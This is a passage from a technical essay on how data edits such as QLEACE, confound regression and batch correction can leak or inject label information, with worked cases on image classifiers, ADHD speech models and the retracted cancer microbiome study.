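| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

These numbers must be the MDLs themselves, although the original caption describes them as increases in MDL from erasure. If they were increases, the column for unedited images would contain only zeros. The effect of an eraser is therefore the difference from that column. QLEACE raised the MDL by 60% for the MLP and by 11% for Swin, and cut it by 67% for ConvNeXt. Taken literally, the caption would mean that QLEACE made the task harder for ConvNeXt, but by less than the other edits did.

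The MLP's result hardly varied between seeds, with a margin of error that rounds to 0.00. This would be consistent with a network that never did better than guessing, however many images it was given.

Swin may have learned to use the leak despite its higher MDL. On CIFAR-10 without z-scoring, its MDL after QLEACE was also above the unedited level, even though its final loss was below it. Quirke and Belrose attribute the higher MDL to the long period of high loss early in training. But their MDL uses the loss at the end of each run, so a slow start should matter only if some runs ended before the loss dropped. Swin may instead need a large training set to learn the injected pattern, so that its high losses on the smaller sets outweigh its low loss on the full one. In either case, an auditor who relied on the MDL alone would miss the backfiring.

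### Which labels the validation images received

QLEACE requires the class of every image it edits. Quirke and Belrose do not state whether they edited the validation images, or whether they used the images' own labels to do it, and they give no link to their code. Judging by their results, they almost certainly did both. Unedited validation images would have lacked the injected pattern, so a network that had learned to rely on it should have done badly on them. Instead, ConvNeXt's MDL, which comes entirely from validation loss, fell to a third of its normal level.

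ConvNeXt's low loss therefore measures how much the edit reveals about an image's class, not any improvement in recognising ships. As with the patients' diagnoses earlier, nobody could apply the edit to a new photograph without already knowing its class.

The leak is more serious when an organisation holds the attribute for everyone. A lender that knows each applicant's sex could apply such a map to every new application. The live data would then contain the pattern too, and a model trained on earlier edited applications could keep using it.

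The same question about validation images arises for the gradient-based method, which edits a fixed set of images but gives no rule for editing new ones. Quirke and Belrose would have had to either optimise the validation images separately or leave them unedited, and the figures do not show which they did. If they left them unedited, part of the higher MDL might come from the mismatch between training and validation images, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the method injects information.

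### Did the other methods backfire?

Quirke and Belrose conclude by urging caution because of backfiring "in all of our quadratic concept erasure methods", but their own results do not support so broad a statement. They report that the gradient-based method raised the MDL in every architecture without backfiring, and in the table above its MDL exceeds the unedited level in all four rows.

They report that this method raised the MDL of feedforward networks much less than QLEACE did, and suggest that some quadratic information may have survived the optimisation. Another possible reason is that QLEACE alters the pictures more visibly, so it may also have disrupted higher-order patterns that would have helped a network classify them.

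Whether ALF-QLEACE can backfire is less clear. The researchers argue that it cannot, because it treats every image alike. But ConvNeXt's MDL fell from 5.09 ± 0.09 to 4.92 ± 0.05 after the edit, a small drop that is still larger than either margin of error. The edit may therefore have backfired mildly on ConvNeXt by making existing information easier to learn, without injecting any.

On the original CIFAR-10 images, ALF-QLEACE slowed most networks less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. Quirke and Belrose suspected that ALF-QLEACE had partly normalised the data by deleting the directions with the largest variance, and normalisation often makes training easier. To check, they z-scored the images, since data already normalised would have less to gain. The outcome was ambiguous because ALF-QLEACE now gave a higher MDL than LEACE for the MLP and LeNet, but still a lower one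 for ConvNeXt and Swin. Swin's results varied too much between seeds for its difference to mean much.

The idea that slanted boxes cause the backfiring is also a hypothesis. The gradient-based method offers some indirect support, since it keeps pixels within the valid range and did not backfire, but it differs from QLEACE in several other ways. A more direct test, which Quirke and Belrose do not report, would be to clip QLEACE's output to the original range and retrain the same networks. If ConvNeXt still beat its unedited baseline, values outside the range could not be the whole explanation.

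### Later work

The image experiments appear to have no published replication. The ESM-2 edit from the comment on *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents* was inspired by QLEACE but involved no training on edited data.

A closer successor to the label-blind approach is CovMatch, an edit that Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied to the internal representations of language models in *MANCE*. After applying LEACE, they found the two directions in which the covariances of two groups differed most and deleted both from every record. They tested CovMatch on 13 language models and three attributes: a person's gender, whether an answer is sycophantic, and whether a response is safe. For each combination, they trained a new neural network to recover the attribute.

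After LEACE alone, that network beat always guessing the larger group by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Adding CovMatch reduced the margin to 8.9 points. Both averages exclude edits that lowered accuracy on a separate task by more than three points, which removed one combination for CovMatch. Differences in covariance therefore accounted for about half of what the network could still find after linear erasure.

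The remaining leakage was 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety, but almost nothing for sycophancy, which LEACE had already dealt with. Deleting a third direction did not reduce the leakage further and began to damage other information. Avitan and colleagues regard the differences in covariance beyond the first two directions as noise. If they are right, most of what their network still detected was in higher-order statistics. Because CovMatch is label-blind, all of that information was already in the representations before the edit.

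## Regressing out a confound before training a nonlinear model

Researchers in medicine and psychology routinely use confound regression to remove unwanted variables from their data. A confound is a variable related to both the features a model uses and the target it predicts. Suppose a clinic wants to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. Many people with ADHD also have depression, which can affect how they speak, so a model might learn to recognise depression and diagnose ADHD on that basis. Here, depression is the protected attribute Z and the ADHD diagnosis is the target.

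For each feature, the analyst fits a linear regression that predicts the feature from the confound, subtracts the prediction and keeps the residual:

x' = x − (a + bz)

The model trains on the residuals left after subtracting the fitted value a + bz from each feature, where z is the confound. When z is a group label, a + bz is the feature's group average, so this edit is Oracle LEACE without the overall average added back. This requires the value of z for every record edited.

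The method is still used. For example, *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025) includes it in all of its modelling pipelines.

Regressing out a confound should normally make predictions worse, because it removes a shortcut. It did in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (2026), which uses measurements of how people walk to tell neurodegenerative diseases apart. Regressing out age and walking speed lowered the AUC from 0.832 to 0.756, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting the nine features that measured absolute durations, an edit made without using the labels, lowered it to 0.755. But *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) found many cases in which regressing out a confound improved predictions.

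### Using the target as the confound

Hamdan and colleagues studied the most extreme case by using the target itself as the confound. A confound helps a model only through the information it shares with the target, so using the target indicates the most that the regression could leak. Nobody would do this in a real study, but it works on any dataset.

In their first example, they trained a decision tree to predict whether a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. They limited the tree to two levels of questions, trained it on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after they regressed out the target. Their code computes the AUC from the tree's yes/no answers, so 0.98 means that the tree was right about 98% of the time, averaged over the two classes.

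The edit barely changed the data. The median correlation between an original feature and its edited version was 0.99. But the group's published notebook, juaml's *4a Walk Through Analyses with Binary TaCo*, shows that the tree switched from using call duration and the number of people employed to using loans and defaults. Before the regression, all customers with no loan had the same value for the loan feature. Afterward, they had one of two values, at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation apart, and the tree put its cutoff between them.

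Hamdan and colleagues tested whether the regression had removed noise and made a real pattern easier to see. They shuffled each feature's values among the customers before the regression, so that the features had no real relation to the target. The AUC on the shuffled features was 0.48 before the regression and 0.99 after it. The preprint by Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) gives 0.52 and 0.98, presumably from a different random shuffle.

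They then repeated the comparison on ten datasets from the UC Irvine repository, a public collection of benchmarks. In five the task was to predict a class, and in the other five a number. They counted a change only if it was probably larger than 0.05 in AUC or R² (the share of variance explained). Regressing out the target improved the predictions of decision trees on eight datasets, random forests (which average many trees) on seven, small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. Logistic and linear regression did worse after the target was regressed out, as expected.

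Real confounds are weaker than the target, so Hamdan and colleagues also simulated confounds whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Random forests improved in five of the ten datasets for at least one of these strengths, and stronger confounds leaked more. With shuffled features, the forests beat chance in nine datasets. So in at least four datasets, the regression could leak without raising the overall score, probably because it removed more useful information than it added. An analyst who looked only for a suspicious improvement would have missed those leaks.

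### Features with few possible values

Hamdan and colleagues traced the leak to two properties of the features. One is limited precision, meaning a feature takes only certain values, such as yes/no or whole numbers.

Suppose people answer a question with a whole number from 0 to 10, and a regression predicts an answer of 7 − 0.01 × age. The edit subtracts this prediction from every answer. A 43-year-old who answered 5 gets −1.57, and one who answered 6 gets −0.57. Both results are 0.43 above a whole number, as is the edited answer of every other 43-year-old. The decimals therefore reveal people's ages, even though age explains almost none of the variation in the original answers.

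The slope does not have to reflect a real relationship. Another of the group's notebooks, juaml's *2b Reason*, uses 1,000 records with a yes/no feature decided by coin toss and a continuous target drawn independently of it. A decision tree could not predict the target from the coin toss, with an R² of −0.01 (a negative value means that always predicting the average would do better). After the researchers regressed the target out of the feature, R² was 0.9985. In a finite sample, the coin tosses and the target correlate slightly by chance, so the fitted slope is not exactly zero, and even a tiny slope is enough to encode the target in the adjusted feature's decimals.

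A similar simulation used a normally distributed feature. At full precision, the feature could not predict the target before or after the target was regressed out. When the researchers rounded the feature to one decimal place, regressing out the target raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70. With a binary target, regressing it out of the rounded feature raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.98.

Another simulation is almost the same as the yes/no example at the start. The researchers took a yes/no feature that was equally common in both classes and swapped two values in each block of 100 records, which made it 48% in one class and 52% in the other. The AUC was 0.52 before the regression and 1.00 after it. They also report that the perfectly balanced feature did not leak, with an AUC of 0.50, but because of a mistyped variable name, the notebook prints the score from before the regression. The conclusion should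 still hold, since the regression has nothing to subtract when the two classes have equal averages.

Hamdan and colleagues found an equally stark effect in medical data when they trained a decision tree to predict a diagnosis of heart disease. Without confound regression, the tree had 117 nodes (questions and final answers) and an AUC of 0.74. After they regressed out the diagnosis, it had five nodes and an AUC of 0.99. They describe the task as using two yes/no features from resting electrocardiograms, but the notebook has 20 columns, and the larger tree there has 115 nodes. Almost all of the small tree's performance came from one column, which records a rare electrocardiogram finding. Patients without the finding originally had a value of 0. The regression shifted these values slightly below zero, by different amounts for patients with and without the diagnosis, and the tree's first cutoff,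 at −0.015, separated the two groups.

A large, complicated model that becomes tiny and nearly perfect after an edit should therefore raise suspicion. A five-node tree is easy to inspect, but the same pattern could easily go unnoticed in a random forest or a neural network.

### Skewed features and extreme values

Continuous features can leak too if they do not follow a bell curve. Suppose 95% of the records in each of two groups follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, and the other 5% have a value of 4 in group 1 and −4 in group 0. The group averages are 0.2 and −0.2, and the regression subtracts them. This makes the averages equal, but it also shifts the two bell curves, which used to coincide, 0.4 apart, so the ordinary records now carry information about their group.

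Hamdan and colleagues simulated a feature of this kind. A decision tree's AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.58 after the regression. When they left the extreme values out of the test data, the AUC still rose from 0.48 to 0.57, so the leak also affected ordinary records. They found a similar pattern in a simplified version of a house price dataset, where the regression moved one group's narrow range of values into the gap between the other group's two peaks.

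Such leaks can add up across features even when each is tiny. In another simulation, a random forest was trained to predict a target from up to 100 unrelated features. Regressing out the target did not help the forest when the features followed bell curves (R² was −0.04 with 100 features), but R² averaged 0.23 when they followed a skewed distribution. Chance correlations again cause each regression to shift the values slightly. A skewed distribution has a steep edge on one side, where even a small shift can be visible, and a forest can combine this evidence across many features.

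The researchers also built a more typical case, in which a yes/no confound affected both the target and a set of skewed features. With one feature, regressing out the confound raised R² only from −0.52 to −0.50. With 100 features, R² rose from −0.02 to 0.18. Modern datasets often have thousands of features, so this mechanism is the more worrying of the two for analysts who assume that continuous data are safe.

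### Diagnosing ADHD from speech

The main real-world test used speech recordings from 126 people with and without ADHD. Software had turned each person's speech into 6,016 continuous features. A random forest trained on the original features had an AUC of 0.71. After Hamdan and colleagues regressed out age, sex, education and Beck Depression Inventory score, the AUC rose to 0.86.

They next regressed out each confound separately and found that regressing out depression caused the increase. Regressing out depression alone raised the AUC to 0.91, higher than regressing out all four confounds together. The depression score correlated with the ADHD diagnosis at 0.61. On shuffled speech features, which contained no information about anyone's speech, regressing out depression still produced an AUC of 0.84.

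None of the forest's ten most important features after the edit had been among the top ten before it. Small decision trees trained on the two most important of these features had an AUC of 0.61 with the original values and 0.70 with the edited ones. Plots of these two features showed that the regression had shifted irregularly shaped distributions apart, as in the simulations.

Some neuroscientists fit the regression only on healthy participants so that it does not remove effects of the disease itself. The software library *Julearn* (2024) offers this as an option. Fitting only on healthy participants did not solve the problem here, because the AUC was 0.79 with shuffled features, compared with 0.83 with the real ones.

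The model could be using depression more than it did before the correction, but a clinician who saw only the final AUC might conclude that the researchers had accounted for depression and that speech was an excellent sign of ADHD. A depressed person without ADHD might then get the wrong diagnosis and treatment.

### Why cross-validation did not prevent the leak

All of these scores came from records not used in training. The bank example used a single train-test split, and the benchmark comparisons used cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests each part with a new model trained on the others.

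Researchers already knew that fitting the confound regression on the whole dataset leaks information from the test data into the training data, because the test records help to determine a and b. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2020) compared this approach with fitting the regression separately inside each round of cross-validation. Fitting on the whole dataset does not necessarily inflate measured performance. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024), which uses maps of connections in the brain, it lowered the correlation between predicted and actual scores by 0.06 for attention problems and 0.09 for a reasoning test.

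Hamdan and colleagues followed the stricter procedure of estimating a and b from the training records only, then used those numbers to edit both the training and the test records. But the formula also contains z, so they had to supply each test record's own confound value. In the yes/no example, a new record from group 1 with a value of 1 would become 0.95, which a trained model already associates with group 1.

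Cross-validation checks whether a pattern found in the training data also holds in the test data. This pattern does, because the analyst introduces it into both datasets.

When the target is the confound, the edit requires the outcome, so it cannot be used on a new record whose outcome is still unknown. QLEACE has the same limitation because it requires class labels. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of error target leakage and suggests catching such errors by asking whether a pipeline could run on a single new record.

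The ADHD pipeline would pass that check. A clinic can give a new patient the depression questionnaire, apply the regression and run the model. The model's AUC might stay about as high among new patients from the same population, because depression helps to predict ADHD there. That AUC would be accurate, but it would not measure what speech reveals about ADHD. The model could fail in a clinic where many patients have depression without ADHD. Only test data in which the two conditions are related differently would expose the problem, and random splits of one dataset preserve the original relationship.

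### A leak or a revealed signal?

Confound regression can also improve predictions legitimately. If a confound adds noise to a feature, removing it may uncover a real signal, which Hamdan and colleagues call "information-reveal". But they also note that, because the regression treats each feature separately, it may leave behind traces of the confound spread across several features and make those traces easier to find. In the terms used here, such traces are residual information, whereas the leak they demonstrate is injected information.

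Hamdan and colleagues check the shuffling test in their code. In the bank data, they drew a random number for each customer, added it to all of that customer's features, and treated it as the confound. The added noise lowered the decision tree's AUC to 0.66, and regressing it out brought the AUC back to 0.76, about the same as on the clean data. With shuffled features, the AUC stayed at 0.50, so revealing a signal does not by itself trigger the test. But the noise was unrelated to the target, so leaking it could not have helped the tree. The check does not show how to separate the two effects when a regression both reveals a signal and leaks a confound, which they acknowledge can happen.

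The test can also miss a leak. In one simulation, a yes/no confound affected both a feature and the target, which were otherwise unrelated. Regressing out the confound raised a decision tree's R² from 0.29 to 0.42, which can only have been a leak. But with the feature shuffled, R² was about zero both before and after the regression. Shuffling had broken the link between the feature and the confound, so the fitted slope was close to zero and the regression barely changed the feature's values. Such a tiny shift is still visible in a yes/no feature, or across 100 skewed ones, but not in a single continuous feature. When the researchers shuffled values only among records with the same confound value, the rise from 0.29 to 0.42 reappeared. This is harder with continuous confounds or several at once, so they used ordinary shuffling elsewhere.

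The preprint proposes a second diagnostic, based on the fitted values a + bz that the regression subtracts. Its reasoning is that if the regression helps by removing something that masked the signal, the fitted values must predict the target less well than the original features did. If they predict it better, the improvement must come from a leak. The fitted values scored 1.0 in the bank data, against 0.75 for the original features, and 0.84 in the ADHD data, against 0.71. With the weaker simulated confounds, they predicted the target better than the original features in three of the ten datasets.

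This test is much weaker than the preprint suggests, because the fitted values are just the confound on a different scale. In the bank example, the confound was the target, so the model was given a rescaled copy of the answer and was certain to score perfectly. With any single confound, the test measures whether the confound predicts the target better than the features do, without examining the residuals, where a leak would have to be.

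A counterexample shows that the argument can fail. Let S and Z be independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The target is S − Z, the only feature is S + Z, and the confound is Z. The feature is useless for predicting the target because the effects of S and Z cancel. Regressing Z out of the feature leaves S, which explains half of the variance in the target and contains no information about Z, so nothing has leaked. But the fitted values, which are just Z, also explain half of the variance, so the diagnostic wrongly indicates a leak.

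The journal version drops most of this argument and relies mainly on shuffling. The fitted values are still a useful comparison for the ADHD result, because they show that a random forest given only the depression score can reach an AUC of 0.84. The shuffled speech features also reached 0.84 after the regression, so they seem to have leaked nearly all the information the depression score could contribute. The real features reached 0.91, which suggests that the forest combined the leaked depression score with some information from the speech itself. Neither test measures exactly how much each contributed.

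### Recommendations and limits

Hamdan and colleagues advise analysts who use confound regression with nonlinear models to first measure how strongly each confound is related to the features and the target, then compare results with and without the regression and investigate any improvement. Shuffling the features can then provide evidence of a leak, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the result varies by chance. If a leak seems likely, they suggest handling the confound another way, such as analysing groups with similar confound values separately or training a neural network to ignore the confound. They warn that these methods also have problems.

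They do not claim to have found every mechanism, and they know of no procedure that can guarantee there is no leak. They found no leaks that linear models could exploit, but do not rule them out. They use "confound" for any variable an analyst suspects of having an unwanted relationship with the features and target, whether or not it causes either. Some of their confounds could therefore be colliders, variables that the features and target both influence. Adjusting for a collider can create a false association through a different mechanism. Colliders cannot explain all the results, though, because the leak also appeared in the simulation where the confound was a common cause of the features and target.

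### Later studies and alternatives

Some of the same researchers later encountered the problem in their own work. Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, recorded 231 healthy adults and tried to predict 66 measures of mental performance from 264 features of their speech, such as pitch and loudness. They regressed out sex, age and education. They could predict only two measures reasonably well, the times people took on the two parts of the Trail Making Test, in which they connect numbers or letters in order.

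Both predictions got worse when the researchers left out the confound regression, which made them suspect a leak. They then tried other models for removing the confounds and tested each result against 1,000 shuffled versions of the features. The p-value is the share of shuffled versions that did at least as well as the real features.

| Method of removing confounds | Part A: R² | Part A: p | Part B: R² | Part B: p |
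|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| Ridge regression | 0.262 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.032 |
| Random forest | 0.057 | 0.001 | −0.171 | 0.069 |
| Extra trees | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.082 | 0.001 |

For part A, linear regression gave one of the highest scores, but one in five shuffled datasets gave a score at least as high, even though their features contained no information about how anyone spoke. For part B, fewer than 2% of the shuffled datasets did, so speech probably contributed something. Kuhles and colleagues conclude that confounds leaked into most of the models and draw only a tentative conclusion about speech.

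They also say that without these checks, they could have presented speech as a possible early sign of cognitive decline, because the original result fitted earlier research on language and attention. That result may have come largely from people's age, sex and education.

The label-blind deletion in the walking study is one way to avoid injecting information, if the analyst can tell which features carry the confound. Other recent methods leave the individual values unchanged. *Mechanism Learning* (2024) generates a deconfounded dataset by resampling and trains the model on that. In a simulated regression problem, the resulting model did worse than an ordinary one on confounded test data but better on data without the confound, as one would expect from a model that has stopped using a shortcut.

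*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) adapts boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, to handle confounding. Residual information was also a problem in its simulations. When the confounding was strongly nonlinear, linear regression could recover little of it from the features, but a nonlinear method could often recover much more.

Researchers can also leave the data unedited and measure how much the trained model depends on the confound. Rane, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this for neural networks trained on brain scans, using a tool called DeepRepViz. They found that sex strongly influenced a model that predicted chronic alcohol use, and that age had a major influence on one that predicted performance on a cognitive task.

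## Batch correction and the retracted cancer microbiome classifiers

Biologists often have to remove the effects of batch, a confound unrelated to the people or cells they study. A batch is a set of samples that a laboratory processed together, and small differences in equipment or reagents between batches can shift thousands of measurements at once. In batch correction, the batch is the protected attribute. Researchers want the correction to preserve the effects of a second label, such as a treatment or a type of cancer.

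In 2020, *Nature* published a study that appeared to identify cancer types from traces of microbes in tumours and blood. Its classifiers used batch-corrected data, and some relied on microbes that the sequencing had not detected in any tumour of the relevant type. *Nature* retracted the study in 2024. Researchers still disagree about whether the correction added information about cancer type or only rearranged information already in each sample.

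### Why researchers supply the group label

The simplest correction, confound regression with the batch as the confound, subtracts each batch's average from its samples. This works if all batches have the same mix of groups. Otherwise, it removes part of the real difference between the groups.

Suppose a treatment raises a gene's activity by 10 units, and a laboratory processes two batches under identical conditions. The first batch has five treated samples and one control, and the second has one treated sample and five controls. The batch averages differ by 6.7 units only because the batches have different proportions of treated samples. Subtracting each batch's average from its samples shrinks the apparent effect of the treatment from 10 units to 5.6.

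Some methods avoid this by using each sample's group. They estimate the group difference by comparing treated samples with controls within each batch, treat the remaining difference between batches as the batch effect, and subtract only that. The software packages ComBat and limma offer this option.

*Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) showed that retaining group differences during batch correction creates a different problem. In the example, the first batch has five treated samples and one control, and the second has one treated sample and five controls. The estimated batch effect depends heavily on the single control in the first batch and the single treated sample in the second. If either is unusual, the estimate is wrong, and the correction applies the same error to a whole batch. An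 error that lowers the first batch by 1 unit lowers five of the six treated samples but only one of the six controls, so it looks like an effect of the treatment.

These errors cancel on average, so the estimated effect is unbiased. But a later analysis that ignores the batches treats all 12 samples as independent, and so underestimates how far off the estimate could be. Nygaard and colleagues quantify this with an effective sample size. A batch with *a* treated samples and *b* controls contributes *ab*/(*a* + *b*) to it. Each batch here contributes 5/6, for a total of 1.67, whereas ignoring the batches gives 6 × 6/12 = 3. The usual test statistic for a difference between groups is therefore about 1.8 times too large.

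This matters most when researchers test many genes at once. With 20,000 genes and no real effects, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 should produce two false positives. In a large study with the proportions above, it would produce about 75. Collecting more samples does not help if the imbalance stays the same, as Nygaard and colleagues confirmed by simulating studies of 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

They also reanalysed a study of two versions of glatiramer acetate, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in which several batches contained only one version. When they supplied the treatment labels to ComBat and ignored the batches afterwards, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When they skipped ComBat and included the batch in the statistical test instead, only 11 did. The original researchers had prepared the data differently, so 2,011 is not their published result. *Thinking points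 for effective batch correction on biomedical data*, a 2024 guide, recommends checking for this problem by correcting the data both with and without the group label and comparing the results.

Like QLEACE, these corrections cannot handle new samples with unknown labels, so *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis* (2013) proposes correcting such samples against a fixed reference database.

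### Which labels the cancer study used

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and Zhu (2020) searched for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large collection of DNA and RNA sequences from cancer patients. For each sample, they counted how many sequence fragments, or reads, matched each genus of microbe. They dropped samples with incomplete records, which left 17,625 samples across 33 cancer types. They then trained boosted decision trees to distinguish each cancer type from all the others, and tumours from normal tissue.

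Many of the classifiers looked nearly perfect. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reports that the one for adrenal cortex cancer detected 96% of those tumours and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of other samples. But these tumours made up only 0.4% of the data, so always answering "no" would have been 99.6% accurate. On the most strictly filtered version of the data, only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than always giving the same answer.

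Before training, Poore and colleagues normalised the data. They used Voom to convert the counts to a logarithmic scale, then used supervised normalisation of microarrays (SNM) to estimate and remove batch effects. They list the variables they supplied to SNM in the study's methods section.

| Variable | Number of values | Role in SNM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample type (primary tumour, normal tissue, blood and so on) | 7 | Preserved |
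| Sequencing centre | 8 | Removed |
| Sequencing platform | 6 | Removed |
| DNA or RNA sequencing | 2 | Removed |
| Source of the tissue, such as a hospital | 191 | Removed |
| Preservation in formalin and paraffin | 2 | Removed |
| Cancer type | 33 | Not used |

Poore and colleagues could not include cancer type in SNM because some types came from only one sequencing centre, which made it impossible to separate the effects of the cancer from those of the centre. SNM therefore never received the label that most of the classifiers had to predict.

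SNM did use the label that the tumour-versus-normal classifiers had to predict, because sample type distinguishes tumours from normal tissue. Poore and colleagues also normalised the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test samples, so the test samples' labels helped determine the corrections.

*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a blog post, demonstrates this danger. Its author simulated 200 samples in four batches and assigned them to two imaginary diseases that had no effect on the microbes. When each batch had a similar mix of diseases, SNM added no obvious pattern. When the mix was uneven, the samples clustered by disease after normalisation. The imbalance was extreme, with every sample in two of the four batches assigned the same disease. The author also wrongly assumed that Poore and colleagues had preserved cancer type, and corrected this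 after one of them pointed it out.

### Empty columns that identified tumours

*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compares the raw and normalised values of the genera the classifiers relied on most. For adrenal tumours, the most important genus in one classifier was Hepandensovirus, a group of viruses that infect crustaceans. All 79 adrenal tumours had zero reads from it. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the dataset had a value that low. A single cutoff could therefore find 90% of the adrenal tumours while wrongly flagging 0.4% of the other samples.

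Another virus, Mulikevirus, had zero reads in all 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer. After normalisation, nearly all the tumours had higher values than the 70 normal tissue samples. Of those normal samples, 38 shared one value and 18 shared another. Gihawi and colleagues also give examples from kidney and lung cancer of bacteria that seemed uninformative in the raw data but became useful to the classifiers after normalisation.

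To find out how much classifiers could learn from such values alone, they selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original study's code. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90, so the typical classifier detected 94% of the tumours of its type and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. For 14 of the types, the area under the curve was at least as high as the original classifier's.

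A specificity of 0.90 is too low for a useful diagnostic test, because fewer than a quarter of the positive results would be correct for a cancer type that makes up 3% of the tumours. But a table containing only zeros cannot distinguish one tumour from another, so all of this accuracy depended on information added to those columns during normalisation.

Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step that went wrong, but the batch labels are a likely source of the error. In an earlier letter, they had plotted the normalised values of Hepandensovirus for samples with zero reads. They attributed the variation in those values to the adjustment for technical variables such as sequencing centre, which was closely linked to cancer type. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten cancer types, including adrenal cortex, came only from the University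 of North Carolina. The centre alone could not single out adrenal tumours, but SNM also adjusted for 191 sources of tissue. If a hospital supplied mainly one type of cancer, that type could have received its own adjustment.

The mechanism may resemble the one in the yes/no example. Zero has no logarithm, so Voom adds a small constant to each count, and the resulting value depends on the sample's total number of reads. Suppose a hospital supplied 100 samples, and a genus with no reads in any of them has the same value in 98 but is 0.3 higher in two that had few reads overall. The hospital's average is 0.006 above the common value. Correcting for this lowers all 100 values by 0.006, so the 98 samples now share a value that samples from other hospitals do not have.

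Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain the repeated values and why the adrenal tumours were at the low end of the range. The gap for adrenal tumours was also about 0.006. Poore's group dismissed it as insignificant, but decision trees can use tiny gaps, as the one in the bank example did. If this explanation is right, the correction backfired in the strict sense, because it added information about each sample's origin to columns that had contained none.

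A filter for uninformative genera might have prevented the problem. Poore and colleagues describe using one on most versions of their data, but not on the most strictly filtered version, which both virus examples come from. A reader who reran the study's code says in a comment on Retraction Watch that it marked 58 genera for removal, including Hepandensovirus, but that they remained in that version.

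The reanalysis also found an error in the raw counts. Poore and colleagues had started from reads that did not match the human genome, but millions of those reads were in fact human, and some bacterial genomes in their reference database contained stretches of mislabelled human DNA. In one bladder tumour, the number of reads attributed to *Streptococcus* fell from 327,985 to one when Gihawi and colleagues used a cleaner database. Even perfect normalisation would not have fixed this error, because it concerned which organisms were present.

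### The defence and the retraction

The original researchers, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, responded in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that the normalisation never used cancer type. They then trained classifiers separately on the samples from each of seven sequencing centres, using both raw and normalised data. The classifiers trained on raw and normalised data had equivalent areas under the curve and relied on similar genera. ConQuR, a newer correction method designed for microbiome data, led to the same conclusions.

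This comparison could not detect the most likely leak. All samples from one centre get the same adjustment for that centre, so the adjustment cannot help a classifier that uses only those samples. The comparison could have revealed a leak through hospitals, which vary within a centre. But the raw counts already predicted cancer type well, so such a leak might have raised the scores very little.

The original study included a different check with a similar weakness. Poore and colleagues split the raw data in half, normalised each half separately, and tested classifiers trained on one half on the other. But they gave both halves the same mix of centres and cancer types, so the normalisation could have produced similar patterns in each, as confound regression did in the cross-validated ADHD models.

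The single-centre results show that the classifiers did not depend entirely on the correction, since the raw counts within a centre also differed between cancer types. Genuine microbes or contamination at particular hospitals could have caused these differences.

*Nature* retracted the study on June 26, 2024. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reprinted, expert reviewers confirmed that some of the findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All authors agreed to the retraction. The notice does not specify how much the normalisation contributed to the decision. By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had reused its data, including one that tried to predict patients' survival from the normalised values.

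### How a label-blind edit can fill an empty column

The retraction did not settle whether the normalisation had leaked. In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, Austin and Korem (2025) argue that a column of zeros can become predictive without any leak. Both had co-authored the 2024 defence.

Their counterexample is the centred log-ratio, a standard transformation for microbiome data. It divides each genus's share of a sample by the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample, then takes the logarithm:

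clr(x) = log(x/g)

Before the transformation, an analyst adds a small number to every share, as Voom does with counts. The geometric mean, g, depends on the whole sample, so every transformed value carries some information about that sample.

Austin and Korem simulated 50 samples with a disease and 50 without it. The diseased samples contained 30 genera and the others 20, and one more genus was absent from every sample. After they added 0.000001 to each share, the typical geometric mean was 0.018 in the diseased samples and 0.0009 in the others. The absent genus therefore had a typical value of log(0.000001/0.018) = −9.80 in the diseased samples and −6.80 in the others. Its values in the two groups did not overlap, so this column alone identified the disease perfectly.

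This edit does not use the labels, so by the data processing inequality it cannot have added information about the disease. The other 30 columns already contained that information, and the edit copied some of it into the empty column. The inequality limits how much information the whole edited record can contain, but it does not stop one column from gaining information from another.

The same thing happened in real data on the vaginal microbiomes of 40 pregnant women. A bacterium found in only one sample became associated with premature birth after the transformation, because overall microbial diversity was associated with premature birth.

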